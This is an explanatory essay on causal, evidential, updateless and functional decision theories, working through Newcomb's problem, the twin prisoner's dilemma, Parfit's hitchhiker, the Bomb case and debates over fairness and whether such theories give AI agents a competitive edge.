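# Do Updateless and Functional Decision Theories Give AI Agents a Real-World Competitive Edge?

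## What do the decision theories say, and where do they differ?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among acts when it is uncertain how things will turn out. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists agree on most of it. They disagree about cases in which an agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause, such as a forecast made yesterday of what the agent would do today. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two established accounts of how to choose in such cases. Researchers concerned mostly with artificial intelligence began developing a third family, the logical decision theories, in about 2009. The best known are updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). Their defenders expect an AI system that follows such a theory to achieve its goals better than a rival that follows CDT or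 EDT, because other parties can copy, test and read software in ways that are impossible with a person.

### Expected utility

All of these theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. A utility is a number that records how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

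EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The words "if act" matter because the probability of an outcome can depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the chance of passing as fixed when studying raises it.

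But there are two ways to let the probability vary with the act, because one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the next toss is more likely to land heads too, although the first toss does nothing to the second. EDT counts evidence of this kind. It uses ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent has done the act:

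EDT: Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The best act under EDT is the one that would be the best news to learn you had done. CDT counts only what the act brings about:

CDT: Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an operation on a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operation removes every arrow that runs into the act, sets the act to a chosen value, and recomputes only what is downstream of it.

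In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) restates EDT and CDT in the language of causal inference. Under EDT, the value of an act is the average utility among agents who in fact perform it, while under CDT it is the average utility if some outside intervention made every agent perform it. Observational data can supply the first, but the second calls for something like a randomised trial.

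### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who predicts such choices correctly 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box, and she has since left. Dollars stand for utility throughout, so twice the money is twice as good.

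An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast:

One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It takes one box. A CDT agent notices that nothing it does now can change what the opaque box holds. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Taking both boxes makes the agent $1,000 richer whatever p is, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually finds the opaque box empty.

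The predictor need not be nearly perfect for this split to appear. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box once her accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because the prize is a thousand times the sure gain. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues on similar grounds that one could stage a Newcomb problem without any fantastic element. He also argues that the rational agent in it takes both boxes. He notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Much of the dispute is about what "winning" means. Causal theorists commonly reply to the figures above that the set-up rewards irrationality. Some grant that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, but insist that the act itself is a mistake.

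Writers call any problem of this type Newcomb-like: the agent's choice correlates with the outcome by some route other than the choice's own effects.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A copy of the agent can play the part of the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, the long paper that sets out FDT, begin with this version. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The payoffs are:

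- 1,001,000 dollars for defecting on a twin who cooperates (T)
- 1,000,000 dollars each if both cooperate (R)
- 1,000 dollars each if both defect (P)
- nothing for cooperating with a twin who defects (S)

The twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither can influence the other.

A CDT agent defects, since defecting adds 1,000 dollars whatever the twin does. The twin reasons likewise and each leaves with 1,000 dollars. An EDT agent cooperates, because learning that she had cooperated would tell her that her twin had too. More generally, let m be the match probability, the chance that the other party's choice agrees with the agent's own. EDT favours cooperation when

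m × R + (1 − m) × S > m × P + (1 − m) × T

and with these payoffs the threshold is again 50.05%. That is no accident. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure, with the twin's cooperation in the place of the full box.

An FDT agent also cooperates, by a different argument. She thinks of her decision as the output of a function, a fixed procedure that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. Her twin runs the same function. If it returns "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets 1,000,000 dollars, and if it returns "defect", both defect and she gets 1,000. She prefers the first, so she concludes "cooperate". The rule is to choose as if setting the output of the decision function you run, wherever anything computes or models that function. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*,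 write it in a form that lines up with the other two:

FDT: Σ P(outcome | do(my decision function returns act)) × U(outcome)

FDT and CDT both intervene on the diagram, but CDT intervenes on the agent's physical act and FDT intervenes on the function that produces it. That function determines the twin's act as well as the agent's own. In Newcomb's problem it also influences the predictor's forecast, because the predictor has a working model of the agent. FDT therefore gives expected values of 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, the same as EDT.

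### Subjunctive dependence

FDT rests on the claim that a forecast made yesterday can in some sense depend on a choice made today. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and explain it with calculators. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, and one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. No signal passes between them and their designs may be quite different, but their displays agree because they compute the same function. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours match only by coincidence and do not depend on each other, since the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one.

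A shared cause, such as the history of arithmetic or of calculator manufacture, is not enough to explain why two calculators agree. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) shows this with an example in its presentation of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010. Mayan engineers and Song-dynasty cartographers separately build multiplying machines and feed them the same pair of six-digit numbers. An observer who has not done the multiplication assigns a probability of one half to the third digit of either answer being even. Once she sees that the digit on the Chinese machine is odd, she should be almost sure that the digit on the Mayan one is odd too. A standard causal diagram does not support that inference. If she already knows that both machines work correctly, the diagram treats the two displays as independent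 and leaves the probability at one half. Yudkowsky therefore added a "logical node" to the diagram, a variable for the answer to the multiplication, with arrows to both machines. A timeless or functional agent puts her own decision procedure into the diagram in the same way.

FDT's advice depends on how a predictor makes its forecast, not just on how accurate the predictor is. Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the forecast does not depend on her way of deciding. In practice, an agent may not know how the forecast was made.

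FDT also has a theoretical problem. A function can have only one output for a given input, so when an FDT agent asks what would follow if its function returned "defect" when it in fact returns "cooperate", it is asking about something logically impossible. This is like asking what else would change if 6288 plus 1048 made 3159. Both FDT papers acknowledge that no one has a satisfactory general theory of such questions. In their worked examples, the answer is obvious and the arrows are drawn by hand. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) adds that an EDT agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents, and a CDT agent can do so from experiments, but nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would find out from observation which things depend on its decision function.

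### Where FDT parts from EDT

FDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem and the twin case. The traditional example where they differ is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. EDT in its simple form favours abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, because abstaining would not lower her risk of cancer. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so her cancer risk is the same in both of the scenarios she compares.

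The smoking lesion problem has the same numbers as Newcomb's problem, which led the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper to argue in 1978 that a consistent agent must either one-box and abstain or two-box and smoke. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems differ even by causal standards. In his thought experiment, a CDT agent is offered two binding promises in advance, one to take a single box and one never to smoke. She accepts the first because it takes effect before the forecast and so causes the predictor to fill the box, but she turns down the second because it has no effect on the lesion.

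The smoking lesion is nevertheless a weak argument against EDT. Defenders of EDT reply that an agent's urge to smoke is already evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also call the problem confused and recommend dropping it, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation that deters them would vanish. They prefer a case involving blackmail. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost the agent 1,000,000 dollars. The predictor sends a letter demanding 1,000 dollars only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and the agent will pay, or the house is infested and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying then implies that the house is clean. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Being disposed to pay changes when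 the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites. Self-knowledge does not help the EDT agent here, since she pays even when she already knows that she will.

### Parfit's hitchhiker and updatelessness

In the problems so far, at least one of the two older theories picks the same act as FDT. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, both fall short on average payoff. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay her 1,000 dollars from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for the agent as losing 1,000,000 dollars.

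Once the agent is safely in the city, paying would cause nothing except the loss of 1,000 dollars, so a CDT agent keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would only be evidence that she has less money. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. If the driver is 99% accurate for both honest and dishonest passengers, an agent who would refuse to pay loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, while one who would pay loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars.

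An FDT agent pays the driver. She asks what her decision function should return for the input "I have reached the city", and the driver's judgement in the desert depended on that output. If the function returns "refuse", she very probably never reached the city. Unusually, she weighs this possibility while she is in the city and knows it.

That feature is updatelessness. Ordinary agents first update, which means they discard the possibilities that their observations have ruled out, and then pick the best act in what remains. An updateless agent asks which policy looked best before any observation came in, where a policy is a rule that fixes an act for every observation the agent might make. Then it follows the policy. The idea comes from Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm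 of an AI with access to its own source code. The universe is a program that calls this algorithm in various places, and choosing an output means choosing what happens at every place that calls it with the same input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a later version of the procedure. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, compute

UDT: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

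where E runs over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f. Find the f with the highest total, and when an input arrives, return whatever that f assigns to it. The calculation takes place once and uses no observation at all. Picking the mapping as a whole, instead of one output at a time, matters when copies of an agent receive different inputs and need to divide the work between them.

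Dai's main example, counterfactual mugging, is harder to accept than the hitchhiker. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, she gives the agent 10,000 dollars, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the money. Dai gives the agent a starting balance of 100 dollars. If the prediction is perfect, a policy of paying leaves the agent with an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050 dollars, and a policy of refusing leaves it with 100. A UDT agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin landed heads and it will get nothing in return. CDT and EDT agents refuse once they see the coin, although they would have wanted to agree to pay before the toss. LessWrong's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* treats that inconsistency as the main reason to look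 for a different theory.

An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and before each draw the algorithm must state the probability that the ball will be red. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining, which is also the answer that ordinary updating gives. The two methods give different answers only when what the agent does after an observation affects what happens in situations that the observation has ruled out.

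FDT therefore combines two ideas that an agent could adopt separately, logical dependence and updatelessness. MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by the kind of dependence they use (evidential, causal or logical) and by whether the agent updates, then work out what each combination does in three problems. One is the transparent Newcomb problem, which has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor has filled the second if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

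| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

The table has no separate row for UDT. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, but MacDermott and colleagues think both are meant to capture the same kind of dependence.

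The agent in the fourth row collects the million in both versions of Newcomb's problem, even though it reasons about causes in the ordinary physical way. It chooses a policy and ignores what it has since observed, and that policy existed before the forecast and caused it. The agent needs the logical kind of dependence only against the twin, because neither twin's policy causes the other's. Updateless EDT, in the fifth row, matches FDT in all three problems without impossible hypotheticals, and MacDermott and colleagues judge it probably an adequate substitute. Any advantage in these cases would therefore not require FDT.

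### When the theories agree

Most decisions are nothing like these. Yudkowsky and Soares state the condition under which the choice of theory makes no difference: CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. (The agent's own decision function is the one permitted exception, since it naturally goes together with the act.) In that case the three expected utilities are equal:

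E(U | act) = E(U | do(act)) = E(U | do(my decision function returns act))

If studying goes together with passing an exam only because it helps a student pass, all three theories recommend studying. This condition fails when someone else acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, or runs a procedure like the agent's own.

People seldom meet exact copies of themselves or near-infallible forecasters. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to meet them more often, since programs are easier to copy than brains and their behaviour is often easier to predict. As such systems spread, they write, "we should expect them to frequently enter Newcomblike dilemmas with each other." MacDermott and colleagues make a similar forecast, reasoning that other agents can duplicate or inspect a system's source code or model weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). The benefit of one-boxing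 depends on how frequently these dilemmas arise. A one-boxer averages $979,000 more than a two-boxer against the 99% predictor, but an agent that never meets a predictor or a copy gains nothing from being disposed to one-box.

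## What does it mean for one decision theory to do better?

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave Newcomb's problem with far more money on average than two-boxers do, so they can ask the causal theorist, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of the story by the philosopher James Joyce that makes this reply more tempting. On a Monday, a rich psychologist who is good at predicting what you do offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to take it. Your choice can't change that balance, so refusing leaves you $1,000 poorer than taking the bill would.

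Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems but would do very well if a predictor paid its followers and punished everyone else. We can discount that success because we already know the rule is bad. The causal theorist cannot discount one-boxing's success in the same way without assuming that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Also, in Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they reach that decision.

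Greene similarly argues that a predictor who paid people for being irrational would pose a different problem from Newcomb's. Greene thinks causal theorists should stop blaming the predictor and admit that agents they consider rational sometimes end up poorer.

### Testing acts or testing theories

Greene argues that the two sides have different experiments in mind. If an experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more every time. If she instead varies the theory that agents follow and lets the predictor study them before filling the boxes, followers of one-boxing theories leave with about a million dollars and followers of two-boxing theories with about a thousand. Both results are ordinary causal effects, the first of the act and the second of the theory.

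A "success-first" decision theory does well in the second kind of experiment. Greene argues for this test on the grounds that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all hold an agent back, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. EDT wins in the original problem but fails the test, because its followers tend to end up as poor as CDT's in the transparent version. Greene suggests that FDT might repair faults in earlier success-first theories but leaves open whether it succeeds.

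The test is limited when the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's adoption of a theory cannot have caused that forecast. Greene says that such a case measures the process that produced the agent, not the agent's way of deciding. An FDT agent would still one-box if the forecast came from a model of its decision function, so Greene's argument does not support everything FDT recommends.

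### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory wins everywhere. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, or only to followers of EDT, and an FDT agent would get nothing in either case. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor responds only to a forecast of the agent's act. The mind reader's prizes are not fair because one depends on behaviour in a different problem and the other on the agent's theory. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

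Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game could place a copy of an FDT agent in the next room and fine anyone who does the same as the copy. The FDT agent always pays the fine, while CDT and EDT agents may escape it. The fine depends only on what each agent does, yet the game is plainly unfair to the FDT agent. A fairer test would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to make such substitutions in general. They also say in their conclusion that they do not know whether FDT is the optimal theory, or even how to define optimality formally.

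The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and later published his reasons in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He objects that "depends only on her behaviour" means different things to different theorists. A causal theorist will say that the payout in Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot affect, so the problem is unfair. An evidential theorist will count an evidential connection as dependence, and by that standard EDT often beats FDT. Schwarz grants that on one reading FDT agents do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

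Greene proposes replacing fairness with a requirement that problems be "theory-extensional", meaning that their rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the theory the agent follows. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, but a problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT does not. Counting the demon as evidence against CDT would be like calling a flu treatment worse than a placebo because someone had poisoned all the treated patients. This requirement is clearer than the original definition of fairness, but it would seem to allow the game with the copy, since the fine there is for an act. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every theory-extensional problem.

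### The shifting meaning of "gets the most utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT achieves more utility, but the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that this claim has a single meaning. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he collects the passages in which they make it. Some are about how well FDT agents do over their lives. Others are about the average result of facing one problem repeatedly. Still others are about an agent's expected utility, but don't specify the point in the problem at which to calculate it. In one passage, they praise an agent for choosing what would be best across worlds in which she observed something else, even if she does worse in the world she is in.

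CDT and EDT, by contrast, assess single acts. MacAskill compares the difference to chess, where checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. If FDT is a procedure for agents to run, then it is not a rival to CDT and EDT as accounts of which act is right. (MacAskill would also let a causal theorist assess dispositions by their consequences, a proposal that a later section examines.)

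The best procedure to run also depends on the world. Yudkowsky and Soares write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill answers that it depends on the situations she will face. If long-dead predictors had filled boxes for her and he did not know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she did not, he would hope for CDT. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope for any other theory. In practice, a creature with limited time does best by using rough heuristics rather than any of the three theories.

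Schwarz draws a related distinction, which the transparent Newcomb problem illustrates. Suppose the predictor forecasts what each agent would do on seeing the second box full, and is right 99% of the time.

| What the agent sees | CDT agent's payoff | FDT agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Second box full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Second box empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over both | $11,000 | $990,010 |

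The CDT agent does at least as well in each situation but far worse on average, because it sees a full box only 1% of the time. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he prefers to compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that standard. He says he cannot prove that his test is the right one.

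But someone deciding which agent to build should care about the average. Schwarz himself describes this person as an engineer who wants an agent to score as much as possible over its lifetime. He doubts that the engineer should always choose FDT, because the environment may punish FDT agents and the engineer can change what the agent wants instead. A CDT agent who cares as much about her twin's payoff as about her own will cooperate, and a sufficiently proud one will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

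In Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have a child. An engineer who could choose only the man's decision theory would not pick FDT, because the man's father has already decided to have him. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

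### Guaranteed Payoffs and the Bomb case

MacAskill's central objection to FDT rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and he presents a case in which FDT violates it.

The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated him to predict which box he would take. Her rule was to put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and to leave Left empty if it took Left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore planted the bomb. He will never meet another predictor, so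 he has no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT both tell him to pay the $100. FDT tells him to take Left, because if his decision function returned "Left" the simulation would have done so too, and the box would almost certainly be empty. To see the arithmetic behind this, let D be the cost in dollars of burning to death and compare the average losses under the two policies:

Take Left on seeing the bomb: 10⁻²⁴ × D

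Take Right on seeing the bomb: about 100

Left is the cheaper policy if D is less than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill replies that this doesn't matter to someone who can see the bomb.

The objection applies to updatelessness more than to the logical part of FDT. An agent who reasoned about the outputs of his decision function but updated on seeing the bomb would take Right. An updateless CDT agent would take Left if his policy was already in place when the predictor ran her simulation.

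### Scoring by the prior

Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, answered the charge of vagueness in comments on MacAskill's critique. Demski argued that UDT, at least, has a clear standard of success, which is that its policy has the highest expected utility according to the prior (the probabilities before the agent observed anything). By that standard, as Demski sees it, taking Left in Bomb is an excellent bet that happened to lose. An agent disposed to take Left avoids the fee with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. If he meets the bomb, he is like a gambler who accepted those odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational.

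MacAskill had seen an earlier version of this reply and thought it proved too much. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. If you score acts by the prior, it seems you should order avocado. Demski answers that you should use the prior to score policies, not single acts. The policy "order whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility, even by the prior, than "always order avocado". In this case, following the best policy leads to the same choice as ordinary updating.

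Demski also proposes that anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the construction. The construction fixes the prior. In Bomb, it includes the simulation and the error rate, so an agent who takes Left should almost never face the bomb. Without that history, the case would just be a choice between death and a $100 fee, which Demski regards as a radically different problem for FDT.

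The rule exposes a gap in the original story, because MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw. Another commenter on the critique considers two possibilities. If the simulation saw an empty left box, the best policy is to take Left when it looks empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so a UDT agent pays the $100 and the objection does not arise. If the simulation saw a bomb, then a man who sees one cannot tell whether he is the simulation. Under UDT, he takes Left for the sake of the real version of himself. A man who cared only about whichever of the two he was would have good reason to take Right, and the commenter grants that UDT cannot accommodate such values. The commenter sees this as a problem for applying UDT to humans, but sees little reason to give an AI those values.

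Scoring by the prior makes "doing better" precise for a single agent facing a fully specified problem. But it does not determine which prior to use when nobody has specified the problem, and Demski says it does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. Interactions between AI systems are likely to involve both.

### Judging a policy or one of its outcomes

In late June 2026, a philosophy blog renewed the case against FDT. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) then offered a repair to the theory and a new reading of Bomb. A pragmatic FDT agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision procedure, using ordinary checks such as comparing code or running randomised trials on a supposed predictor. It departs from CDT only if acting on such a match has a higher expected payoff. This approach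 gives up any general theory of impossible hypotheticals and makes the agent's advantage depend on what it can find out.

On this reading, Bomb is like a ransomware attack. The attacker encrypts a company's data only if it expects the company to pay, because attacking a company that refuses brings costs but no ransom. A company with a firm policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but it suffers a large loss if the attacker wrongly expects it to pay. Critics of FDT judge it by that loss, while its defenders judge it by how the policy does overall. We can't settle which of them is right by appealing to the meaning of "rational".

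Yudkowsky and Soares give a blackmail case of this form with less extreme stakes. A blackmailer has a program that, once running, will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs the agent $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the error rate were above 0.1%, the agent would pay.

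In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) tries to settle the dispute by giving up the word "rational". He suggests that FDT's defenders have been studying which commitments an agent would have wanted to make in advance. Critics could then accept nearly all of FDT's practical advice while still calling it irrational to take the bomb. Schmied also rewrites the bomb case so that the predictor explicitly forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Wei Dai, the originator of UDT, objected in the comments that the meaning of "rational" matters more than making the advice palatable. Schmied himself does not consider the compromise the whole truth, and argues in *Decision theory and metaphysics* that the full view needs metaphysical commitments.

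Whether a theory gives an AI system a competitive edge is a narrower question that we can answer without deciding what "rational" means. A developer chooses the system before it meets any predictor, so the relevant comparison is between policies. MacAskill also treats "what should we code into an AI?" as a separate question, and expects a messy answer that depends on the world and the agent's computing power.

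### Three measures of an edge

Success can be measured in at least three ways when comparing policies. A firm that wants its software to earn money cares about absolute payoff, which is how much an agent gets in a given environment. A party to a conflict may care more about relative payoff, which is how much more or less an agent gets than the agents it deals with. Population share is the proportion of agents that follow a theory after rounds of copying and replacement, and it shows which kinds of agent become common.

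These measures can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose a large population is half logical agents and half causal agents. They play the twin prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with the payoffs given earlier, and no agent can tell its partner's type. The matching process gives an agent a partner of its own type 10% of the time and a random partner otherwise. A logical agent therefore has a logical partner 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55% of the time, and a causal agent has one 45% of the time.

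The causal agents defect, while the logical agents cooperate because they know that they will all make the same choice. Cooperating earns each logical agent an average of 0.55 × 1,000,000 = $550,000, whereas each would get $1,000 if they all defected. A causal agent averages 0.45 × 1,001,000 + 0.55 × 1,000 = $451,000.

| Measure | Logical agents | Causal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | $550,000 | $451,000 |
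| Average lead over partner | −$450,450 | +$450,450 |
| Share after one round, if numbers grow in proportion to payoff | 55% | 45% |
| Share after one round, if the richer partner replaces the poorer | 27.5% | 72.5% |

The logical agents earn more overall, but they never earn more than the partner they are paired with, and they earn far less than any causal agent they meet. They spread if agents multiply in proportion to what they earn, but if the richer member of each unequal pair replaces the poorer, they lose almost half their numbers in a single round.

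The result also depends on who meets whom. If r is the chance that the matching process deliberately pairs an agent with its own type, the logical agents' lead in average payoff is

1,000,000 × r − 1,000

whatever the mix of types, as long as they go on cooperating. They earn more whenever r is above 0.1%. With purely random pairing, causal agents earn $1,000 more, so a lone causal agent among 99 logical ones would out-earn them, a possibility that a later section takes up. If numbers then grow in proportion to payoff, the logical agents dwindle until they make up less than one in a thousand of the population. At that point cooperating is no longer worthwhile even by their own reasoning, so they defect too and everyone earns $1,000. A population made up entirely of logical agents would have earned $1,000,000 each.

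## How often do people face cases where the theories differ?

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the two problems are the same, and that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life." He was replying to some philosophers who dismissed Newcomb's problem because they thought intuitions about such an odd case were worth little. If Lewis is right, people often face choices of this kind. Whether the decision theories differ on those choices depends on how closely people's decisions are correlated, and why.

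### Another person as a predictor

Lewis reaches his conclusion by removing inessential details from Newcomb's story. The prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, so long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, because a machine could fill the box according to the result of any process that would be evidence of what the agent does. The obvious example is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in the same situation to see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate or a pattern of bits in a computer.

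The easiest replica to find is another person facing the same choice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That person is probably a poor replica, but a poor one may be enough for EDT to recommend cooperating. EDT favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the other prisoner only has to match the agent's choice slightly more than half the time. Lewis was a causal theorist who thought the agent should defect however alike the two prisoners were.

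The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that players who are confident of choosing alike can't take two of the four outcomes seriously, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, answers that Lewis's argument doesn't require such confidence, and that players can take all four outcomes seriously at an accuracy of 50.05%.

### How much correlation is needed?

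The threshold is that low only because the prize dwarfs the temptation. Most real dilemmas are less lopsided. Rearranging EDT's condition for cooperating gives the match probability m that any set of payoffs requires:

m > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

R − P is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. T − S is the difference in payoff between exploiting the other player and being exploited. The threshold is always above one half and rises towards 1 as the gain from mutual cooperation shrinks.

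| T, R, P, S | Match probability needed |
|---|---|
| 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 50.05% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 71.4% |
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 75% |
| 2,100, 1,100, 1,000, 0 | 95.45% |

The second row has the payoffs that textbooks often use. In the third, each player can pay 1 to give the other 2. The last row is Badici's example of a Newcomb problem with a small prize. In a footnote, Lewis allowed for cases where the other person is too unlike the agent, or the temptation is too large relative to the prize. Every theory then recommends defecting. He still called such a case a version of Newcomb's problem, but a "non-problem". So prisoner's dilemmas can be common even if the theories rarely disagree about them.

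A high rate of matching is also not enough by itself. In the third row, let x be the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and y the chance if the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 2x − 1 on average and defecting is worth 2y, so cooperating is better only if x − y is more than one half. Suppose 90% of strangers cooperate whatever the agent does. An agent who cooperates will be matched 90% of the time, but x − y is zero, so under EDT she should defect. The philosopher J. Howard Sobel made a similar point against Lewis in 1985, arguing that a player can be nearly certain that both will do the same thing for unrelated reasons. Badici accepts this but thinks Lewis's argument survives, because a replica is someone who reasons similarly, not someone who happens to choose the same act.

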